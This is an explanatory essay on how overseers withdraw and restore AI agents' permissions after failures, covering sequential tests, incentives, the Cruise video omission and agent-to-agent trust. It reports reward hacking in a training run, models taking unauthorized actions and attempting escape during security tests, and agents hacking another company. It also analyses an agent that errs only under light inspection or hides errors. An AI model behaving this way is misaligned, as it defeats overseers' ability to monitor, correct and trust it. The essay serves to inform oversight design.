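|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 325 | – |
| 1 | about 580 | one failure is never enough |
| 2 | about 834 | run 185 |
| 3 | about 1,089 | run 440 |

A sound agent takes about 415 runs on average to finish the test, and a faulty one takes about 250. A fixed-length test with the same permitted error rates would need 628 runs and allow up to two failures. The test saves more runs when the agent is faulty, which is also when the saving matters most if the runs are real work.

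The sequential test needs far fewer than 3,000 runs because it only has to show which of two failure rates fits the results better. After 325 clean runs, 0.1 percent fits much better than 1 percent, but the overseer can be 95 percent confident only that the rate is below about 0.9 percent. An agent with a failure rate between the two, such as 0.5 percent, would pass about 38 percent of the time. The overseer should therefore choose the two rates to fit the break-even rate for checking. For a $5,000 error, the break-even rate worked out earlier is 2 percent, so an agent that fails in 0.5 percent of runs should pass anyway. For a $20,000 error, the break-even rate is 0.5 percent, so the company should set the higher of the two test rates below 1 percent.

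Looser requirements make the test much shorter. Accendo Reliability gives an example that compares failure rates of 1 and 5 percent, with a 10 percent chance of rejecting a good batch and a 20 percent chance of accepting a bad one. A batch passes after 37 items without a failure and is rejected if two of the first 29 fail. This test might be strict enough for restoring an agent's permission to read logs, but not its permission to change balances.

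Wald's test doesn't use the overseer's prior beliefs. A Bayesian overseer can use the same running ratio but start it at the prior odds of a fault. If a bad update has made a fault 80 percent likely, the ratio starts at 4 instead of 1, and it takes about 480 clean runs to reduce it to 1/19, which means a 5 percent probability of a fault. If the overseer started at 1 after the same update, the agent would pass after 325 clean runs with a 17 percent chance of still being faulty.

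### Checking too often

An overseer who uses a fixed-length test has to wait until it ends before looking at the result. Looking early and stopping at the first convincing result makes errors more likely, because each look is another opportunity for a result to seem convincing by chance. Extending a test that the agent has failed has the same effect.

Suppose the company requires 3,000 clean runs, and the agent's true failure rate is exactly 0.1 percent. The agent then has only a 5 percent chance of passing. But if it fails once, the overseer may extend the test to 4,700 runs, which is enough for 95 percent confidence with one failure. Allowing this extension raises the agent's overall chance of passing to 7.6 percent, and allowing another to 6,300 runs after a second failure raises it to 9.4 percent. Each of the three standards gives 95 percent confidence only if the overseer chooses it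 in advance and doesn't move to the next one after a failure.

*Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes this problem in canary tests at Netflix, where developers repeatedly ran tests meant for a single use because they wanted to catch bad releases early. To measure the effect, Lindon and colleagues simulated 100 comparisons between two identical versions and tested for a difference after every new pair of results, up to 5,000 pairs. A correct test at the 5 percent level should raise about five false alarms. Two standard tests raised 57 and 64, while a sequential test, which allows for continuous checking, raised none.

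Netflix's sequential test compares two random groups of users, one with the new version and one with a copy of the old. It stops when it finds a difference, or when it can rule out any difference large enough to matter. Without that second rule, a test of a good release might never end. In one release, a bug prevented some devices from playing anything, and the test detected it in 11 seconds. In another, it took 65 seconds to find that videos were starting slightly late. Netflix's previous method would have needed 30 minutes or more.

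The test also measures more than averages. A release can leave the average delay unchanged but give a few users a very long wait, which Netflix counts as a serious fault. Similarly, the company's agent could have the same average loss as the clerks but make smaller errors on most days and a disastrous one every few months.

Most overseers of agents don't have Netflix's traffic, so they won't get answers in seconds. An agent that takes 500 actions a day would take only 25 a day in a canary with 5 percent of the work, and would need 13 days to complete 325. The work may change over a trial that long, which Lindon and colleagues consider a weakness of their method for rare events. *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022) shortened canary tests by adjusting for other factors that affect the result. The company could do something similar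 by comparing the agent with the clerks separately for simple and complicated orders.

### Choosing the share of work

Giving the agent only a small share of the work, as a canary, limits the harm when errors are discovered late, because the agent does less work in the meantime. If the company sees every error immediately, a smaller share does not reduce the total harm. A faulty agent with a 1 percent failure rate makes about 2.5 errors before Wald's test stops it, whatever its share of the work, and with a smaller share those errors take longer to appear.

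Suppose each wrong balance costs the company $5,000, and the company learns of it three days later, when the customer complains. During those three days, an agent handling 5 percent of the work makes another 0.75 errors on average, costing $3,750, while an agent handling all of it makes another 15, costing $75,000.

| Share of work | Actions per day | Average days until a sound agent passes | Expected harm from a faulty agent |
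|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25 | 20 | $16,250 |
| 20% | 100 | 7 | $27,500 |
| 100% | 500 | 4 | $87,500 |

The smaller the agent's share of the work, the more people have to do until it passes. If it would cost $2,000 a day for people to do all of the agent's work, a sound agent with a 5 percent share costs the company about $38,000 before it passes, and one with a 20 percent share costs about $11,200. On these figures, restoring all the work at once is cheapest if the probability of a fault is below about 16 percent. A 20 percent share is cheapest if the probability is between about 16 and 70 percent, and a 5 percent share is cheapest above that.

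A smaller share of the work is better when the possible fault is more severe. An agent that gets 10 percent of balances wrong would make about 150 errors in the three days before the first complaints if it had all the work, and seven or eight if it had 5 percent. The company could start at 5 percent for a few days to rule out a fault that bad, then move to 20 percent for the longer test, much as Spotify does with its releases.

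### How Anthropic stopped and resumed work in 2026

Anthropic's pauses in 2026 show how a company restores several kinds of work with different risks. The first pause involved a small rollback. In February, researchers saw signs of reward hacking in a training run for a model called Mythos Preview, such as notes the model left for a "reviewer" on tasks where nobody had mentioned one. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the environments that had produced the habit, and resumed from a version of the model that had not yet learned it.

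The later pauses were broader. The spring freeze followed a backlog of faulty training environments, and the summer pauses followed unauthorized actions by Claude models during security tests.

| Work | How long it stopped | What had to happen first |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to the environments used for training | About a month from April | A rebuilt review process, with new certification for each repaired environment |
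| Anthropic's own cybersecurity tests of unreleased models | Briefly, in the summer | Automatic blocking of escape attempts and stronger isolation for high-risk tests |
| Outside organizations' cybersecurity tests of unreleased models | Resumed by August 31 | New practices for isolation, instructions and live monitoring |
| Higher-risk training environments | Several weeks, with some still closed on August 31 | Automatic blocking, and for some also a manual review or a better monitor |

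The April freeze stopped changes to the environments while training continued. Anthropic used the month to inspect them, flagged more than 10 percent for faults, and reinstated those only after repair. This was closer to testing each permission separately than to a full reset, because each environment's return depended on its own condition. Human judgment was the weak point, as reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms and left flawed environments in training too long. Anthropic has been tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning.

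The pause in outside cybersecurity tests was a temporary hold. It most resembled a full reset in that Anthropic stopped a whole class of work at once, but testing resumed when the new safeguards were ready, and the models didn't have to pass easier tests first. Anthropic told Axios that the pauses in some training environments were similarly meant to give it time to install live monitoring and strengthen isolation (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*).

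Anthropic reopened the higher-risk training environments in stages. Most training resumed within weeks, but environments stayed closed if the new monitor could not yet cover them or if a person needed to inspect them. Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet strict exit criteria before going back. Most had done so by early summer. The reassignment began before the July incidents, so it was a precaution rather than a response to them.

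Most of Anthropic's conditions for resuming the tests concerned the test setup: sound isolation, instructions that set clear limits, and a monitor that could stop the model. None required a model to complete a set number of clean runs. That is reasonable if the only cause was a badly configured test, but Anthropic also blamed faults in the models. Better isolation limits the damage those faults can do, but it doesn't show that they are gone. Showing that would require clean runs in a sealed environment that include the kind of temptation that caused the original failures.

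OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after its agents broke into another company's systems, according to Nolan (2026, *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). A fixed period gives everyone a date to plan for, but two weeks may be too short to find the cause or much longer than needed. On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

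Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the summer's pauses were a good first step but that the industry needs predictable, verifiable pacing instead of "ad-hoc decisions to slow down". OpenAI has since set a rule in advance for when to pause work. Its new monitoring is designed to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour, and to pause the work automatically if they can't resolve the alert in that time. The rule doesn't cover how much evidence should be needed to restart the work.

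## When the agent or its maker reacts to the rule

The calculations so far assume that failures happen at the same rate however the overseer responds to them. But a developer that could lose a customer after a failure may test its agent more carefully, or it may keep quiet about the next failure. The rule for withdrawing permissions can therefore change how often failures happen and how many the overseer hears about.

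### How much punishment deters carelessness

Suppose the company rents its ordering agent from a developer for $10,000 a month. The developer can spend $2,000 a month on testing its updates, and the company can't see whether it does. With testing, the agent causes a serious failure in 2 percent of months, and without testing in 12 percent. If the company suspends the agent after each failure, a careful developer loses $8,000 in profit for every month of suspension. Skipping the tests saves $2,000 but adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a suspension, so testing pays if

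0.10 × $8,000 × months of suspension > $2,000

Excluding an agent for three months after a failure is enough to make testing worthwhile for its developer. A careful developer has a failure about once every 50 months, so its agent would still be at work 94 percent of the time. Permanent exclusion would also make testing worthwhile, but after five years about 70 percent of careful developers would have lost the contract through bad luck.

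*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) analyses the same problem in cartels, whose members agree to limit production to keep prices high. Each firm sees the market price but not what the others produce, so a low price may mean that somebody cheated or only that demand was weak. Every firm would cheat if nobody responded to low prices, but a permanent price war would end the cartel the first time demand dipped. In the model, the firms respond to a low price with a price war that lasts a fixed number of periods, then cooperate again.

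No firm in the model cheats, so bad luck causes every price war. The firms have to fight anyway, because otherwise cheating would be profitable. This need to punish blameless firms conflicts with Bayesian updating, under which a company restores an agent's permissions as soon as the evidence shows that the agent is sound. If the company always does that, a developer that skips its tests has less to fear from a failure. The conflict disappears if the investigation can establish whether the developer did the tests, since the company can then penalize only careless developers.

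Harsh penalties work best when they follow clear signs of carelessness. Suppose spot audits find test records missing in 8 percent of months if the developer skips the tests, and in 0.1 percent if it runs them, because records sometimes get lost. The penalty for missing records would have to be just over $25,000 to deter skipping, but a careful developer would pay only about $25 a month on average. A penalty for failures would only have to be $20,000, but it would cost a careful developer an average of $400 a month.

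If a failure is very weak evidence of carelessness, no suspension is long enough to deter the maker from skipping tests. Suppose testing reduced the monthly chance of a failure only from 2.2 to 2 percent. Even permanent exclusion would then add about $800 to the expected cost of skipping the tests, less than the $2,000 saved. The company would have to inspect the tests directly.

### Penalties that grow with the record

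A fine could deter the developer as effectively as a suspension while letting the company keep using the agent, but a developer can't pay more than it has. *Large Risks, Limited Liability, and Dynamic Moral Hazard* (Biais, Mariotti, Rochet and colleagues, 2010) derives the best contract for a manager who can reduce the chance of rare, large losses but can't pay for them. The manager is paid, and the firm grows, only after a long enough period without losses. A loss stops the payments, further losses stop the growth, and accumulated losses shrink the firm.

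The firm has to shrink because a manager with little left to lose has little reason to take care. The company could apply the same idea by holding back part of the developer's fees. In the example, the developer needs at least $20,000 at stake for each copy of the agent, since skipping the tests saves $2,000 and raises the chance of losing that stake by 10 percentage points. If the company holds $100,000, the developer can run five copies. After failures that cost it $40,000, the remaining $60,000 supports only three, so the company withdraws two. This supports stepwise demotion in which the amount the developer still has at risk determines the size of each step.

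In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom reported a similar pattern in communities that shared pastures, forests and irrigation channels. The longest-lasting ones mostly used graduated sanctions, with small penalties for a first offence and heavier ones for repeated or serious offences. In some Japanese villages, guards could settle a minor offence for a little money and saké, while the worst offenders risked banishment. Ostrom argued that a small penalty reminds people that someone is watching, whereas a heavy one can make a normally cooperative person resentful. But members of these communities also monitored each other closely, so her case studies can't show how much of the communities' success came from the mild penalties.

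These arguments rest on premises that fit developers better than agents:

| Premise | AI agent | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Loses something it values when permissions go | Only if training has given it such an aim | Yes, its fees |
| Knows the rule and past penalties | Only through its instructions, memory or training | Yes |
| Can choose to take more care | Within a task, but it can't choose its training | Yes |
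| Can keep its level of care hidden | Partly, since the overseer can rerun it and read its logs | Yes |
| Can't pay for the largest losses | Yes | Often |
| Helped to write the rule and monitors others under it | No | Rarely |

Demoting an agent limits the harm it can do, but an agent that keeps no memory between tasks cannot learn from the demotion. Deterrence is therefore mainly a reason to penalize the developer. An agent that has learned to seek its grader's approval might still react to a demotion rule in its instructions, but it may find hiding an error easier than avoiding one.

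### When reporting a failure pays

Some failures come to light only if the developer reports them. Suppose a report leads to a full reset that costs the developer $40,000 in fees, and the company would end a contract worth $200,000 if it discovered a concealed failure. Reporting pays if

cost of reporting < chance of discovery × cost if discovered

$40,000 < chance of discovery × $200,000

Reporting a failure is cheaper for the developer than concealing it only if the chance of discovery is above 20 percent. If a reported failure led only to a one-level demotion that cost the developer $4,000, a chance above 2 percent would be enough. If the company imposed the same full reset on reported and concealed failures, concealing a failure would be cheaper unless discovery was certain.

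Unreported failures also make the company's estimates less reliable. Suppose the company has a 10 percent chance of discovering a failure that goes unreported, and the agent has 40 failures over several years. With a one-level demotion for reported failures, the company would learn of all 40. With a full reset, it would learn of about four, and would have only those from which to estimate how often a failure has a broad cause.

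Aviation regulators encourage reporting by protecting people who report and sometimes punishing those who don't. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential safety reports from American pilots, air traffic controllers and others. Somebody who reports an accidental violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, as long as it involved no accident or crime and they have no recent violations. In 2001 Denmark passed a law that protected aviation staff who reported promptly and made it an offence not to report. Reports from Danish air traffic controllers rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. Some of the increase probably came from minor events that nobody had previously had to report, but controllers had clearly left many incidents unreported before the law.

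The Danish protection does not cover sabotage or gross negligence, so leniency towards people who report need not extend to recklessness. With AI agents, withdrawing permissions to contain the harm also costs the developer money. The company could contain the harm without this penalty by paying the developer as usual during any hold that follows a prompt report. It can also make discovery of the agent's failures almost certain by keeping logs where the agent can't change them.

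### Cruise and the missing footage

In 2023, California first partially restricted the robotaxi company Cruise, then took away its driverless permits. On the night of August 17, a driverless Cruise car entered a San Francisco junction on a green light and collided with a fire truck answering a call. The collision injured the car's passenger. A 50 percent fleet cut followed, limiting Cruise to 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night.

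Hull (2023) reported that officials had ordered Cruise to halve its robotaxi fleet. KQED's *Cruise Robotaxi Fleet Will Be Halved After 2 Crashes in San Francisco* says instead that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) asked for the cut and Cruise agreed. In a statement quoted by Carscoops, the department also described an agreement, but reserved the right to suspend or revoke Cruise's permits after an investigation. The cut was therefore formally voluntary, though Cruise knew what might follow if it refused. It limited how many cars could do harm but did not restrict how the remaining cars could drive.

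On October 2, a hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked hard, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over to a safer place with her still underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour and making her injury worse. According to an engineering analysis that Cruise commissioned, the software had misclassified the crash as a side impact, which called for pulling over instead of an emergency stop, and had failed to detect that the car was already in the outermost lane.

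Cruise met with the California DMV the next day. According to the DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the footage Cruise showed ended at the car's first stop, and nobody from the company mentioned that the car had moved again. The DMV learned of the second movement from another government agency and received the full video on October 13. On October 24 it suspended Cruise's permit to carry passengers in driverless cars because of how the car had behaved and because Cruise had misrepresented safety information.

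The California DMV issued a second order that day, suspending Cruise's permit to test driverless cars (California DMV, 2023). The car in the crash had not been operating under that permit, but the department reasoned that the test cars might behave similarly. It assumed the cause was broad until someone could show otherwise. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) confirms that Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver on board. Cruise went further than the order and paused all its driving nationwide, including cars with people at the wheel.

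The California State Assembly paper on these events wrongly states that the department revoked Cruise's permit. The department suspended two permits and invited Cruise to apply for their return. The paper also mentions claims that Cruise paused the video before the dragging, but the orders establish only where the footage ended, not why. Cruise never regained permission to operate without a human driver, so in practice the suspension was permanent.

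The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise and its owner General Motors hired to investigate, concluded that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the meetings with officials. Cruise had meant to play the full video without explaining it. Poor internet connections probably disrupted the video in three of the meetings, and nobody pointed out what the officials might have missed. The firm did not find that the evidence established an intent to mislead. But in its report, which Cruise (2024) filed with another state regulator, the firm acknowledges that it interviewed no government officials and that a forensic review couldn't determine which video the department saw.

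Cruise later made a more serious admission. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, the company accepted responsibility for giving the federal road safety regulator a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. Cruise's written report left out the dragging, and the company did not correct the omission in another report ten days after the crash. Cruise agreed to pay $500,000 and to meet certain conditions for three years while prosecutors deferred the case. It received credit in the settlement for cooperating and for publishing the law firm's findings.

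The law firm blamed Cruise's silence on poor leadership and a fixation on correcting news reports that a Cruise car had caused the original collision. Fear of the regulator may have contributed, but the case is better evidence of the consequences an omission can have than of why people make one.

Since April 2026 the California DMV has been able to order limits on an autonomous vehicle company's fleet, area or hours instead of negotiating them. *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (California DMV, 2026) also lists speed limits among the possible restrictions. The department can also require a person in the car, and it can impose such restrictions immediately if there is an imminent hazard. These powers allow a graduated response to poor driving, but under the adopted text, misrepresenting safety information is still grounds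 for immediate suspension or revocation.

They also make the department less dependent on what companies volunteer. Companies must now report stranded cars every quarter, whereas the department previously learned of them only from social media and the news. Each car must also keep a read-only recording of its sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision. This would help to explain most crashes, but the dragging happened after the collision, so a recording of only the required minimum would not have included it.

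### Unreliable evidence as grounds for a reset

An overseer who can't trust the evidence about an agent has good reason to withdraw the permissions that rest on it. Concealment works like a broad cause, because a developer that leaves failures out of one report may have left them out of others. In its second order, the department gave Cruise's omission as a separate reason for suspension because it made it harder to judge whether the cars were safe.

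But the permissions the agent keeps should depend on how much reliable evidence is left. Suppose the company's agent has a record of 1,000 clean runs, and the company discovers that the developer had been deleting failures. If the company had checked 200 of those runs itself and found no errors, the expected failure rate on that evidence alone is 1/202, or 0.5 percent. That is below the 2 percent limit used earlier, so the agent keeps its permission. If the company had checked only 20, the rate is 4.5 percent and the agent loses its permission. A full reset is justified only if every permission depended on the developer's records.

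One objection is that evidence can go missing innocently. A log that stops at random is still a fair record of the period it covers, whereas removing the failures makes the whole log misleading. When the overseer cannot tell which has happened, as with the Cruise video, it is safer to exclude everything from the same channel until somebody has compared it with an independent source.

A second objection is that resetting permissions after every reporting error would discourage corrections. A developer that found an omission in last month's report would have a reason to leave it uncorrected. The calculation about reporting applies here too, so the company should treat a prompt correction much more leniently than an omission the company finds on its own.

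### Errors that depend on the inspection

An agent's record can also mislead without any false report, if the agent makes fewer errors when reviewers are checking everything. In Dodge's plan for production lines, suppose reviewers return to light checking after 50 clean actions and then check one in ten. If the error rate is constant, missed errors make up at most about 2.2 percent of actions. The higher limit that Lieberman proved for a changing rate also covers errors that depend on the phase of inspection. With *i* as the clearance number and *f* as the fraction checked, Hryniewicz gives it as

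(1/*f* − 1) ÷ (*i* + 1/*f*) = 9/60 = 15%

The agent reaches this limit by making no errors under full checking and only errors under light checking. It passes its 50 checked actions, then makes ten errors on average, the last of which reviewers catch, so they miss nine errors in every 60 actions. This limit assumes that the agent can't tell which actions reviewers will check. If it could, it might make an error in every unchecked action and never return to full checking, so errors would get through in up to 90 percent of actions.

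Critics of the 15 percent figure consider it unrealistic for factories. Hryniewicz cites a 1965 source that describes the worst case as a process run by an all-knowing "evil demon" that tries to outsmart the inspector. A machine that stamps metal has no such aim, but an AI model may be able to work out from its instructions or from reviewers' replies how closely they are checking, and the developer certainly knows the rule. Errors can also depend on the inspection phase without any scheming, for example if staff give the agent harder work once it has earned lighter checking.

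Doubling the clearance number to 100 would reduce the limit to 8.2 percent, and checking one action in five would reduce it to 7.3 percent. Under the plan by Derman and colleagues, a reviewer who finds an error also checks the rest of its group. This reduces the limit to 8.4 percent and adds almost no work as long as the agent behaves well. An agent trying to get the most errors past this plan would make about three in each group of ten, because reviewers would catch it too soon if it made more.

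### How AI agents withdraw trust from each other

Some companies now have AI agents check the work of other agents, so a model may decide how to respond to a failure. In *Trust Between AI Agents*, Chen (2026) tested how six models do this. Four agents played a game in which they needed a four-part password to escape, and each knew only one part. Three of them ran the model under test, while the fourth followed a script that determined when its answer was wrong. An agent could pay a coin to check another's part. An agent that submitted a wrong password died, and if nobody submitted one, the game eliminated an agent at random.

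Chen measured trust by how much less an agent checked than the same model did with no memory of earlier games:

| Model | Checks per game, no memory | Partner always right | Partner wrong in first game only | Share of checks on that partner, no memory | Share after the early error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 24% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 24% | 25% |
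| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 7% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 | 3% | 28% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 14% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 | 26% | 22% |

GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly treated the early error as having a narrow cause and aimed more of their checks at the partner responsible. Chen describes the two Claude models as re-checking the whole team. Opus did check more often without singling anyone out, but after a single early error Sonnet checked no more than it did with a partner that was always right. After errors in the first two games, both Claude models directed more than half of their checks at the partner.

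Trust returned more slowly than it had formed, and the timing of the errors mattered as much as their number. Sonnet directed 57 percent of its later checks at the partner when the errors came in games 1 and 2, but only 24 percent when they came in games 1 and 5. A Bayesian overseer would probably have ended up trusting the partner with consecutive errors more, because it then gave nine correct answers in a row, compared with six for the other, although two errors in a row can justify more suspicion at first.

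More checking did not make the agents safer. Gemini 2.5 Flash checked the most but survived only 44 percent of the games with a faulty partner, compared with 84 percent for GPT-5.1. Almost all of Gemini's deaths came from rounds in which nobody submitted a password. Chen concludes that requiring agents to check each other as much as possible is not a safety policy. That is right where delay does harm, as it did for Waymo's stranded cars, but checking every action does less harm when the actions can safely wait.

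The samples were small, with five to ten series of games for each condition with memory, and the puzzles were simple arithmetic. The scripted partner also couldn't hide an error or behave better when the others were checking. But a company could run a similar test on a model before putting it in charge of other agents, to find out whether one failure would lead it to distrust the agent responsible, the whole team or nobody.
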